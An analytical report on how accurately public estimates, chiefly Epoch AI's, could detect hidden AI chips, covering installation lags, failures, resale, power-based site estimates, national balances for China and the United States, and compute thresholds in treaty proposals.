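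Epoch AI uses that range to estimate that Google was running 69% of the computing power it owned at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 55 to 88%. Suppose inspectors knew exactly what Google had bought but could count only the running chips. Under the rule for lopsided intervals, Google could then hide more than a third of those chips, or about 1.3 million H100e, before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing.

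Applying one typical delay to every chip can also mislead. Epoch AI gives the example of an industry in which two thirds of chips wait in storage for a year and the rest go into service immediately. The world's stock tripled in 2025, from roughly 6.7 million to 20 million H100e. In the example, an analyst who assumed a one-year delay for every chip would count 6.7 million as running instead of the correct 11.1 million.

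Inspectors with access could avoid these errors by also counting chips stored in warehouses, since those chips have serial numbers too.

### Chips waiting for power

In October 2026 Business Insider reported that some Amazon data centers had room for more racks but not enough electricity to turn them on. According to 龙, in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, internal documents showed that Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion a month after that. Amazon was holding some of these racks in intermediate warehouses.

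A GB300 rack contains 72 chips, and Epoch AI cites prices from $3 million to $4 million a rack. At those prices Amazon expected 90,000 to 120,000 chips in August and 54,000 to 72,000 in each later month. A single month's deliveries would exceed the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's balance. Amazon has not disclosed how many went into storage or for how long. A spokesperson called storing finished hardware near data centers standard practice and denied that the company lacked a plan for installing it, according to SecurityDog (2026), in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*

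The documents also describe a process called Early Rack Receipt, under which Amazon takes ownership of equipment before the racks reach the data center. Amazon used to pay only after installation, so the change puts chips on its books earlier. If a supplier removes chips from its records at delivery and the buyer adds them only at installation, chips in a warehouse appear in neither account. An agreement would have to define a single moment when responsibility passes from seller to buyer.

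Amazon shares this problem with Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" (quoted in Tunguz, *What if we run out of capacity*).

Zitron (2026), a critic of the AI industry, gives a much larger estimate in *Where're All The AI Chips?*. Starting from $374 billion of "construction in progress", the article estimates that more than $200 billion of GPUs are in warehouses. At GB300 prices, that would be at least 3.6 million to 4.8 million chips, or seven to ten months of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. The estimate depends on how much of the construction in progress is idle chips, because that category normally also includes unfinished buildings, power equipment and servers that technicians are already installing.

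Epoch AI argues that severe bottlenecks can't last long without reducing chip sales, because companies won't keep buying chips they can't install. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, similarly says in 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026) that the company orders servers only a few months ahead and would stop if it didn't need them to fill its buildings. But Early Rack Receipt shows that buyers will take scarce chips early to keep them from competitors, and Epoch AI accepts that such stockpiling can happen for a while.

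Sellers can hold large stocks too. In late 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Inspectors who visited only data centers would miss unsold servers.

### Failure and retirement

Epoch AI thinks an AI chip's working life is likely three to six years. Commercial practice fits that range. Jassy says most of Amazon's server agreements run for five years, and Nvidia's A100, which first shipped in June 2020, was still renting at good prices in October 2026.

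In a stock of 1 million chips, the number that reach the end of their lives each year depends on the chips' ages as well as their lifespans. The table compares a stock that has equal numbers of chips of every age to one that has tripled every year.

| Working life | Retired per year, equal ages | Retired per year, tripling stock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 333,000 | 77,000 |
| 4 years | 250,000 | 25,000 |
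| 5 years | 200,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 years | 167,000 | 3,000 |

The world's computing power tripled in 2025, but the number of chips grew more slowly because newer models are faster. Most real stocks should therefore fall between the two columns. Inspectors who know the delivery dates can narrow the range considerably, and they should be suspicious if an operator retires many chips that are less than two years old.

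Failures are harder to check because a chip can break at any age, and few operators publish their failure rates. The best-known figures are from 2024, when Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. It attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. At that rate, about nine such faults would occur each year for every 100 chips. The rate of permanent failure is probably well below that, because some faulty chips work again after a restart or repair. The figures may also not apply to newer chips, which run in denser racks.

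Suppose 3% of a stock of 1 million chips fail each year but the operator reports 4%. The operator can then write off 10,000 working chips every year, or 50,000 over five years. Each year's 10,000 chips provide about 25,000 H100e if they are GB200s but only about 3,200 if they are A100s, so false reports matter most for new chips.

Chance could not explain the difference, because if chips fail independently at a rate of 3%, the annual number of failures has a standard error of only about 170. But inspectors don't know the normal failure rate. To have a 95% chance of catching a one-point overstatement from the totals alone, they would have to know that rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Rates could easily vary by more than that between models and buildings.

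Testing the discarded chips would be far more effective. In this example, a quarter of the 40,000 chips reported as failed still work. If the operator presented all 40,000, inspectors who tested 11 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that worked. One working chip would not prove diversion, since some faults are intermittent, but several would justify testing many more. A careful diverter would present dead boards instead, or say that a scrap dealer had already crushed the originals.

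### Replacement, resale and proof of destruction

When a manufacturer replaces a failed chip, the data center has to remove one serial number from its list and add another. The manufacturer may repair the failed chip and send it to someone else. At a 3% annual failure rate, up to 30,000 chips a year from a stock of 1 million could return to the supply chain this way. Counting every replaced chip as destroyed would leave the repaired ones out of the inventory.

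A resale also needs matching entries, even if the chips stay where they are. According to a Financial Times report that 龙 cites, Amazon was seeking to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to a separate company financed by outside investors and then rent them back. At $40,000 to $50,000 each, that would be 160,000 to 200,000 chips. The sale would remove them from Amazon's stock in an account organized by owner but change nothing in one organized by building. Inspectors who combined figures from the two accounts could miss these chips or count them twice.

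Scrapping is the easiest removal to fake because it leaves no chip for inspectors to check later. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, safeguards on nuclear material end only when an operator has consumed the material or diluted it so far that nobody could practicably recover it. A similar rule for chips would keep a failed chip in the inventory until inspectors had confirmed its destruction.

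Operators could store failed boards under seal until the next inspection, which would take little space. Inspectors would then match each serial number to the register and check that the board carried the registered chip, since a label is easy to move. They could read an identity stored in a working chip's circuits, but a dead chip may not respond, so they might have to examine the die itself. They would then watch a machine shred the processor dies and the memory, which could be worth salvaging where it is scarce. A photograph or a dealer's certificate would be much weaker evidence, because an operator could use the same pile of crushed boards to support several claims.

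### Estimating chips from a building's power

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a known data center holds from its power supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center survey explains how. Analysts count the cooling units and fans in satellite images and estimate how much heat they can remove. From this they derive the building's IT power, which is the electricity available to servers and networks. Then they divide by the power each chip needs:

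number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. Analysts who know only the power of the whole facility first divide it by the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

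With both overheads included, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 chip about 2,090. A facility with 100 megawatts of total power could then hold:

| Peak PUE | If all are H100s | If all are GB200 chips | Computing power of the GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 57,000 | 40,000 | 101,000 H100e |
| 1.4 | 49,000 | 34,000 | 86,000 H100e |

The choice of PUE changes the count by 17%, while the choice of chip changes the computing power by 76%. Analysts usually have to infer the chip type from when the building opened and what its owner was buying at the time.

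An operator can also replace old chips with new ones, which raises a site's computing power much faster than its electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100e across four TPU models, on 237 megawatts of IT power. By the third quarter of 2028, it expects the site's computing power to more than quadruple to 904,000 H100e, while IT power rises by two thirds to 395 megawatts.

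Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval extends by a factor of about 1.54 in each direction. The operator of a single site could then hide 58% of its chips before inspectors who knew the chip model had a 95% chance of detecting the diversion. If 86 equally large sites had independent errors of this size, the smallest detectable diversion from their total would be about 9%. The true figure would be higher, because every estimate uses similar overheads and many use the same cooling model.

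Some errors are larger. Epoch AI at first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans, although a single building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Additional evidence helps, as at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, where Epoch AI compared six sources that gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building and settled on 147.

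Cooling and power equipment also indicate how many chips a building could run, not how many it contains. If a data hall were only 60% full, an estimate based on its full capacity would be two thirds too high. An inspector might then accuse an honest operator of hiding chips that had not arrived yet. At sites like Amazon's, the estimate could instead be too low, because it would leave out racks without power.

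### How much capacity the data center survey locates

Epoch AI's survey covered 13 American sites at its launch, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents delivered worldwide (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The estimated share for December 3, 2026, is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

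The interval is wide because both parts of the fraction are uncertain. The estimate of computing power at known sites depends on the power method, and the estimate of the world total depends on sales estimates and the installation lag. With the end-2025 figures, for example, sites containing 7.4 million H100e would hold 46% of the operating stock if the lag were three months but 61% if it were six.

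The remaining chips are not necessarily hidden, because the survey mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Those smaller sites can still hold many chips, since the table above shows that 100 megawatts can support around 100,000 H100e. Finding undeclared sites would require a separate search.

The survey and the sales estimates are also not fully independent of each other. Epoch AI uses its database of chip owners to infer which chips a building contains, but it estimated some of those owners' stocks from their buildings. It says it uses only the independent parts of the database to avoid circular reasoning. An inspector comparing the two totals would have to do the same.

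### Estimates for the leading AI developers

Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, regardless of who owns the chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025. The last column applies the rule for lopsided intervals to each developer.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Smallest detectable diversion |
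|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 43% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 51% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 63% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 21% |

The interval widths mostly reflect how much each company has disclosed. SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because the company has stated how many chips its two main data centers contain, but the installation lag still affects the estimate. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly different median of 635,000 H100e and an upper bound of 787,000, because it allows for a one-in-three chance that part of a second group of 110,000 chips was already running.

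OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converts into a chip count using Nvidia's sales mix. This power model includes a 10% chance that the figure covers whole buildings instead of only IT equipment. A second model divides OpenAI's cloud spending by rental prices and gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the power model's result. But for the end of 2024, the spending model gives 506,000 and the power model 384,000, a difference of about 30%.

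The figure for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or an error in the memo could explain the difference.

For Google and Meta, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips the parent company owns and then what share of them is in operation. It then has to guess how much of that share goes to the AI lab rather than to other work, such as choosing advertisements. For Meta's lab it assumes 33 to 80%, a range it calls "pretty rough". An inspector checking Meta's total stock wouldn't need to make this guess, and the interval for the chips Meta owns is much narrower, from 1.87 million to 2.84 million H100e.

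Inspectors also couldn't add these figures to the stocks of cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the same hardware would be counted under both its user and its owner.

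## What published stock estimates imply for countries

Published estimates allow a rough accounting of the chips in China and the United States at the end of 2025. They imply that China could have hidden about half its computing power, or roughly 900,000 H100e, before inspectors using only public information had a 95% chance of noticing. The United States has better company records, but its stock is about eight times as large, so it could have hidden several million H100e.

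Both results are calculated from Epoch AI's data, but Epoch AI has not published them. Such figures are marked "calculated" in the tables.

### The published limit on hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of a million hidden chips is the closest thing to a published limit. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in their worldwide total, 15.7 million have a named owner, 1.12 million belong to unnamed customers in China and 3.36 million belong to others.

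These figures are in H100e, not chips. Koopmanschap and Barten took them from Epoch AI's ownership database, and Epoch AI puts worldwide sales through 2025 at about 20 million H100e. The breakdown also matches. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of that total, or 14.3 million H100e. Adding 0.85 million for CoreWeave and 0.55 million for xAI, now part of SpaceX, gives 15.7 million.

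The Chinese figure of 1.12 million can't be a count of chips. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 alone, which at about $12,000 each would be about 1.5 million chips. The H20 is so much slower than the H100 that Epoch AI counts all those H20s as only about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

The type of chip behind an H100e figure matters a lot to anyone searching for hidden hardware. A million H100e could be 400,000 Blackwells or nearly 7 million H20s, and the H20s would need far more space and electricity.

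### Unattributed chips and missing chips

Most of the 3.36 million H100e in Epoch AI's "Other" category are probably in ordinary commercial use. Epoch AI believes the most important owners in this group are neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialize in AI. The category also includes research laboratories, businesses that buy their own chips, and what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States support but companies mostly own.

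A few published clues give a rough breakdown:

| Part of "Other" | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI projects | 1.3 million | Calculated from their 15% share of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue |
| The next 15 neoclouds after CoreWeave | Up to 0.85 million | An estimate, cited by CoreWeave, that it is larger than all of them together |
| Tesla | 0.12 million | Company figure for September 2025 |
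| Smuggled into China | 0.66 million | Epoch AI's median |
| Everyone else | 0.4 to 1.3 million | Calculated |

The first row assumes that Nvidia supplied about two thirds of the 13 million H100e sold in 2025. The last row is a range because some neoclouds also run sovereign AI projects, so the first two rows may count the same chips twice.

The smuggled chips belong in this category because Nvidia did sell them, usually to server makers or small cloud companies. Epoch AI assumes that none of them came from sales that Nvidia attributed to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. The smuggled chips and the last row together bring the computing power without an identifiable owner to between 1.1 million and 1.9 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten's "on the order of a million" is therefore a reasonable estimate of unattributed stock, but it is much weaker as a limit on hidden stock, for two reasons.

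First, knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the 20.2 million H100e, or about 3 million. At least 12.7 million therefore had a named owner but no known building. Epoch AI's survey has since grown to cover almost half of the world's operating computing power. But a company with millions of chips could still keep 100,000 of them in a building nobody has identified, so the limit holds only if all the named owners are honest.

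Published stock estimates are even less informative for China, because Epoch AI assigns Chinese chips to the country as a whole and not to particular companies. The data don't show which company holds any of the 1.12 million H100e. The upper limit on the size of a secret Chinese cluster is therefore China's entire stock, including smuggled chips.

Second, the calculation treats the 20.2 million total as exact. A standard error of 5% would be 1 million H100e, as much as the whole unaccounted remainder. An error of that size is plausible. Epoch AI's intervals for single chip types usually imply standard errors of 20 to 25%, although errors partly cancel across chip types, and its count of Nvidia's recent chips came within 2% of Nvidia's own. The total also leaves out smaller chip makers, which could add up to 2 million H100e, and any chips Nvidia had made but not sold. Nvidia's inventory was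 worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to companies

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips each customer buys, but it does report that the five hyperscalers together accounted for slightly more than half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch AI divides this revenue among the five using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending.

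Analysts attributed about 11% of Nvidia's 2024 data center revenue to Meta. If that figure had stayed the same in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta was rapidly building AI data centers. Epoch AI considered this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13% for 2025.

It then converts shares of revenue into shares of chips. Large customers pay less per chip, so they get more chips for each dollar than the average buyer. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and receive a discount d, the correction is:

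chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and d between 5 and 10%, hyperscalers get 3 to 6% more chips than their revenue share suggests. This correction is small compared with the disagreement about the shares. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon and Google each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue, and considers a share as low as 5% or as high as 15% unlikely for either company.

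Other chips are easier to assign. Google owned essentially all of its TPUs through 2025, and Amazon owned its Trainiums. TPU ownership is changing in 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive has mentioned a gigawatt of them for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates would contain about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. An analyst who still assigned every TPU to Google would overstate Google's stock and understate Anthropic's, but the American total would be unaffected.

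CoreWeave has the narrowest published interval because it discloses the most. It told investors that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which rose to 850 megawatts, so Epoch AI converted the increase into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. The table compares the result with other estimates. Its last column uses the rule for lopsided intervals.

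| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Smallest detectable diversion (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's stock | 852,000 | 811,000 to 866,000 | 6% |
| Huawei's 2025 output | 530,000 | 450,000 to 620,000 | 27% |
| Meta's stock | 2.3 million | 1.87 to 2.84 million | 34% |
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 82% |

Even CoreWeave's interval may be too narrow. For the chips already in operation, Epoch AI gives a median of 781,000 H100e and an interval from 758,000 to 805,000. It checked this figure using the ratio of computing power to electricity at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and got 734,000, which is below the lower bound.

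Epoch AI also seems to have mixed up chips and H100e in its account of CoreWeave. It adds 79,000 "GPUs" awaiting installation to about 496,000 in operation, but gives a total of 520,000 instead of 575,000. The 79,000 is almost certainly in H100e. By Epoch AI's assumptions, the uninstalled chips were for 60 to 80 megawatts of new capacity, which is enough for roughly 30,000 Blackwells, or 75,000 H100e. The final total appears to be correct, but an inspector who copied the 79,000 into a chip count would overcount by almost 50,000 chips.

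Errors in the estimates for different companies are also correlated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that each Nvidia customer's interval reflects uncertainty about both Nvidia's total sales and the customer's share of them. An error in total sales shifts every customer's estimate in the same direction. But errors in the shares mostly cancel in a national total, because chips wrongly assigned to Microsoft are usually missing from another American company's estimate. The American total should therefore be more reliable than the figures for individual companies.

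### The world total in late 2026

The world's stock of AI computing power has roughly doubled since the end of 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e. If sales kept growing at that rate, cumulative sales would have reached about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026 and would reach 50 million by the end of December.

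Epoch AI sees signs that growth has slowed somewhat, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. However, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites represent about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the computing power in operation. The 12 million probably includes planned capacity, since Liang's list covers sites under construction as well as working ones. If so, dividing it by 27% is not a valid way to estimate the total in operation. The division gives 44 million H100e in July 2026, but at the 2.5-fold growth rate, companies had sold only about 32 million by then, and not all of that was running.

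The ownership data and the smuggling estimate both end in 2025, so the national balances below use that date.

### A balance for China

Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million H100e for China excludes smuggled chips. It consists of legal purchases of about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia and a small number of AMD chips, plus about 720,000 H100e from Huawei.

This explains why Epoch AI also calls 660,000 smuggled H100e "roughly a third" of China's total. Adding the smuggled chips to the 1.12 million gives a total of 1.78 million, of which they make up 37%. If the 1.12 million already included them, their share would be 59%. Epoch AI also describes the nearly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling allegations as about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. This fits the same reading, since a quarter of 1.12 million is 280,000.

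| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Basis of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia | 400,000 | 280,000 to 570,000 | Assumed |
| Huawei, with a few AMD chips | 720,000 | 510,000 to 1.02 million | Assumed |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Total | 1.8 million | 1.3 to 2.7 million | Calculated |

The two assumed intervals have upper bounds twice their lower bounds, as most of Epoch AI's do. The Huawei interval is wider than Epoch AI's own for 2025 because analysts disagree so much about Huawei's output. The interval for the total assumes the three errors are independent. If they were fully shared, it would run from 1.1 million to 3.2 million.

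With an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million H100e for China's stock, the smallest detectable diversion is about 920,000 H100e, or 52% of the true stock. China's declaration would have to fall to 860,000 H100e, less than half of what it has, before a comparison with public estimates had a 95% chance of exposing the gap.

A more natural way to cheat would be to declare every legal chip and hide every smuggled one. China would then declare 1.12 million H100e out of 1.78 million. Inspectors would flag the declaration if their own estimate exceeded it by a factor of more than 1.44, which means an estimate above 1.6 million H100e. They would have about a two in three chance of catching the omission.

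Smuggling accounts for about 85% of the variance in the balance. If inspectors knew exactly how many chips smugglers had brought in, the smallest detectable diversion would fall from 920,000 to about 490,000 H100e. Exact figures for Huawei and for legal sales would lower it far less.

Trade records could reduce the uncertainty about smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nuclear inspectors call such a gap a shipper/receiver difference. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 107,000 H100s at $30,000 each, or 71,000 Blackwells (178,000 H100e) at $45,000 each. In H100e, these quantities are between a sixth and a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

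The comparison is useful because the two records come from different governments. Some of the gap could have innocent causes, such as servers without AI chips or goods that the two countries classified differently. Smugglers can also use other routes, so matching records for Malaysia would not show that smuggling had stopped.

The balance also leaves out China's smaller chip makers. Chinese companies other than Huawei shipped about 840,000 AI cards in 2025, according to IDC. If these cards were on average a fifth to a third as fast as an H100, they would add 170,000 to 280,000 H100e, bringing China's stock to about 2 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, from customs and production data, that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Ten percent of 20.2 million H100e is also about 2 million. The two methods share some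 inputs, so their agreement is only modest evidence for this figure.

China's share has probably fallen since then, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its stock has still grown, though some of the growth depends on which locations the balance covers. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100e, so this stockpile equals a third of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. An agreement would have to specify whether chips in Hong Kong belong to China's balance, and when they enter it.

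### A balance for the United States

The American balance looks different depending on whether inspectors count chips by owner or by location:

| Owner | Stock at the end of 2025 (H100e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | Epoch AI |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Epoch AI |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 7.0 million | Calculated |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | Epoch AI |
| xAI | 0.55 million | Epoch AI |
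| All seven companies | 15.7 million | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Chips in the United States, whoever owns them | 14.5 million | Calculated |

The last row applies Epoch AI's finding that 72% of computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The resulting US total is lower than the total for the seven companies, even though it also includes chips that other companies own. If both estimates are right, at least 1.2 million H100e belonging to the seven must have been abroad, which is more than China's official stock. But this is a small difference between two large numbers, and it would disappear if the US share were six percentage points higher.

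The remaining 18% of the world's computing power, about 3.6 million H100e, is outside the United States and China. An agreement that covered only those two countries' territory would leave it out, though American and Chinese companies own or rent some of it.

If each hyperscaler's stock had an independent standard error of 21%, the American total would have a standard error of about 10%, which is this high because Google holds so much of the stock. Shared errors, such as a wrong price for Nvidia's chips, could make it larger, while Nvidia's statements about its combined sales to hyperscalers should make it smaller. An error of 10% is therefore a reasonable assumption.

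With a standard error of about 10%, the smallest detectable diversion from a stock of 14.5 million H100e would be 4.8 million under the 3.29 sigma rule. With a standard error of 5%, it would be 2.4 million. Both figures assume that the error adds to the stock. If it multiplies the stock instead, as the lopsided intervals imply, the 4.8 million would fall to 4.1 million.

The public can estimate the American stock more accurately than the Chinese one in percentage terms, but much less accurately in absolute terms. At an error of 10%, a diversion from the American stock could be more than twice the size of China's entire stock and still go undetected. Analysts would need an estimate of the American stock with a standard error of 1.9% to detect a diversion of 920,000 H100e, the same amount as for China.

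More disclosure could make smaller diversions detectable. If all seven companies published as much as CoreWeave, and the interval for CoreWeave's stock were as reliable as Epoch AI believes, the estimate of each company's stock would have a standard error of about 2%. The smallest detectable diversion from their combined 15.7 million H100e would then be about 450,000 if the errors were independent and 1 million if they were fully shared across companies. The errors would probably be partly shared, because analysts would use the same figures for how much power each chip needs.

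But these disclosures come from the companies themselves, which could leave out any chips they were hiding for their government. A foreign inspector would want to compare the disclosures with TSMC's records in Taiwan.

### How the size of the stock affects detection

As at nuclear plants, the same percentage error can hide a larger diversion from a larger stock. All the entries in the table are calculated by applying the 3.29 sigma rule to three stocks, which can be counted in either chips or H100e.

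| Standard error | Stock of 1 million | Stock of 5 million | Stock of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,300 | 16,500 | 66,000 |
| 1% | 33,000 | 165,000 | 660,000 |
| 5% | 165,000 | 820,000 | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 330,000 | 1.6 million | 6.6 million |

A stock of 1 million chips with an error of 5% allows the same undetected diversion as a stock of 5 million with an error of 1%. Countries with larger stocks therefore need more accurate records to give other parties the same assurance.

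The smallest detectable diversion also grows over time as the stock grows, unless estimates become more accurate. The world's stock rose from about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 20 million a year later, and may reach 50 million by the end of 2026. If the error stayed at 5%, the smallest detectable diversion would rise from 1.1 million to 3.3 million and then to 8.2 million H100e. To keep it at 1 million, analysts would have to reduce their error from 4.5% to 1.5% and then to 0.6%.

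The relative error could shrink if companies disclose more. But the largest errors in public estimates, such as those in prices and customers' shares, grow in proportion to sales. Smuggling is even less predictable, because it depends on export controls and enforcement as well as on how many chips exist.

### What different observers could detect

The balances above use public information. An intelligence service or a treaty inspector would know more, though nobody has published how much more. The table shows what each could detect under stated assumptions.

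| Observer | Assumed knowledge of China | China (H100e) | Assumed error for the United States | United States (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Epoch AI's smuggling range | 920,000 | 10% | 4.8 million |
| An intelligence service | Smuggling range narrowed to a factor of two | 600,000 | 5% | 2.4 million |
| An inspector with complete company books | 0.1% error in the whole stock | 6,000 | 0.1% | 48,000 |

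The middle row is the most speculative. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining their methods. Agencies can intercept orders, follow payments and recruit employees, which should help most with detecting smuggling. But access to secrets doesn't guarantee a more accurate total. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 capacity at no more than a quarter of what Epoch AI later estimated, although the department may have been counting fewer kinds of chips.

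An intelligence service also doesn't have to rely on a balance. A single intercepted order could expose a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, which would be far too small to noticeably change the totals in the first two rows. But the service may be unwilling to show its evidence to other governments, since that could reveal how it got it. Anyone with the same records can check a balance.

The inspector's error of 0.1% means the books wrongly include or omit about one chip in a thousand. Company books could plausibly be that accurate, because companies have to track such expensive equipment for their own purposes. But the figure of 6,000 for China is realistic only if the books cover every chip. Chinese companies' books might leave out smuggled chips entirely, in which case the balance would miss 660,000 H100e.

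To find those chips, the inspector would need records from manufacturers, server makers, distributors and owners worldwide. If the error were 0.1% of a worldwide stock of 20 million H100e, smuggling on that scale would be clearly detectable. But a worldwide balance could show only that the chips had left their declared owners, so the inspector would need other evidence that they were in China.

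## How large a diversion would matter

Public estimates could miss hundreds of thousands of hidden H100e, but whether that would be dangerous depends on what someone could do with them. Chips have no official equivalent of the 8 kg significant quantity for plutonium, and the limits in published proposals range from 16 to 100,000 H100e.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a dangerous AI system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges this and sets its limits low as a precaution.

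### Limits in existing proposals

The MIRI draft would require any cluster above 16 H100e to be in a declared and monitored facility. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many. The cluster limit supports the training limit, because 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Cost also influenced the choice of cluster limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident.

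Other proposals limit how many operations a cluster can perform per second. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025) and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025). Converted into H100s at 16-bit precision, they are:

| Proposal | What happens above the limit | Operations per second | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Registration and monitoring | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 |
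| Miotti and colleagues | License required | 10^17 | 100 |
| Aguirre | License required | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Aguirre | Ban | 10^20 | 100,000 |

An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so the last four counts would halve if the proposals allowed for that.

Studies of detection also use 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, but to describe what searchers can find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities above 10,000 H100e if nobody tries to hide them. If someone does, they think a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could escape notice. A cluster smaller than these could still be dangerous.

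### From training compute to chips

Limits on total training compute need one more step, because a small cluster can do the same work as a large one if it runs for longer:

number of chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilization × time)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies this formula to a run of 10^27 FLOP, which is about 15 times the estimated training compute of GPT-5 and the level that both Miotti and Aguirre would ban. The run needs about 19,800 H100s if it uses 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization for 740 days without interruption. The table shows how this number changes with other assumptions.

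| Duration | 20% utilization | 40% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 days | 40,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 |
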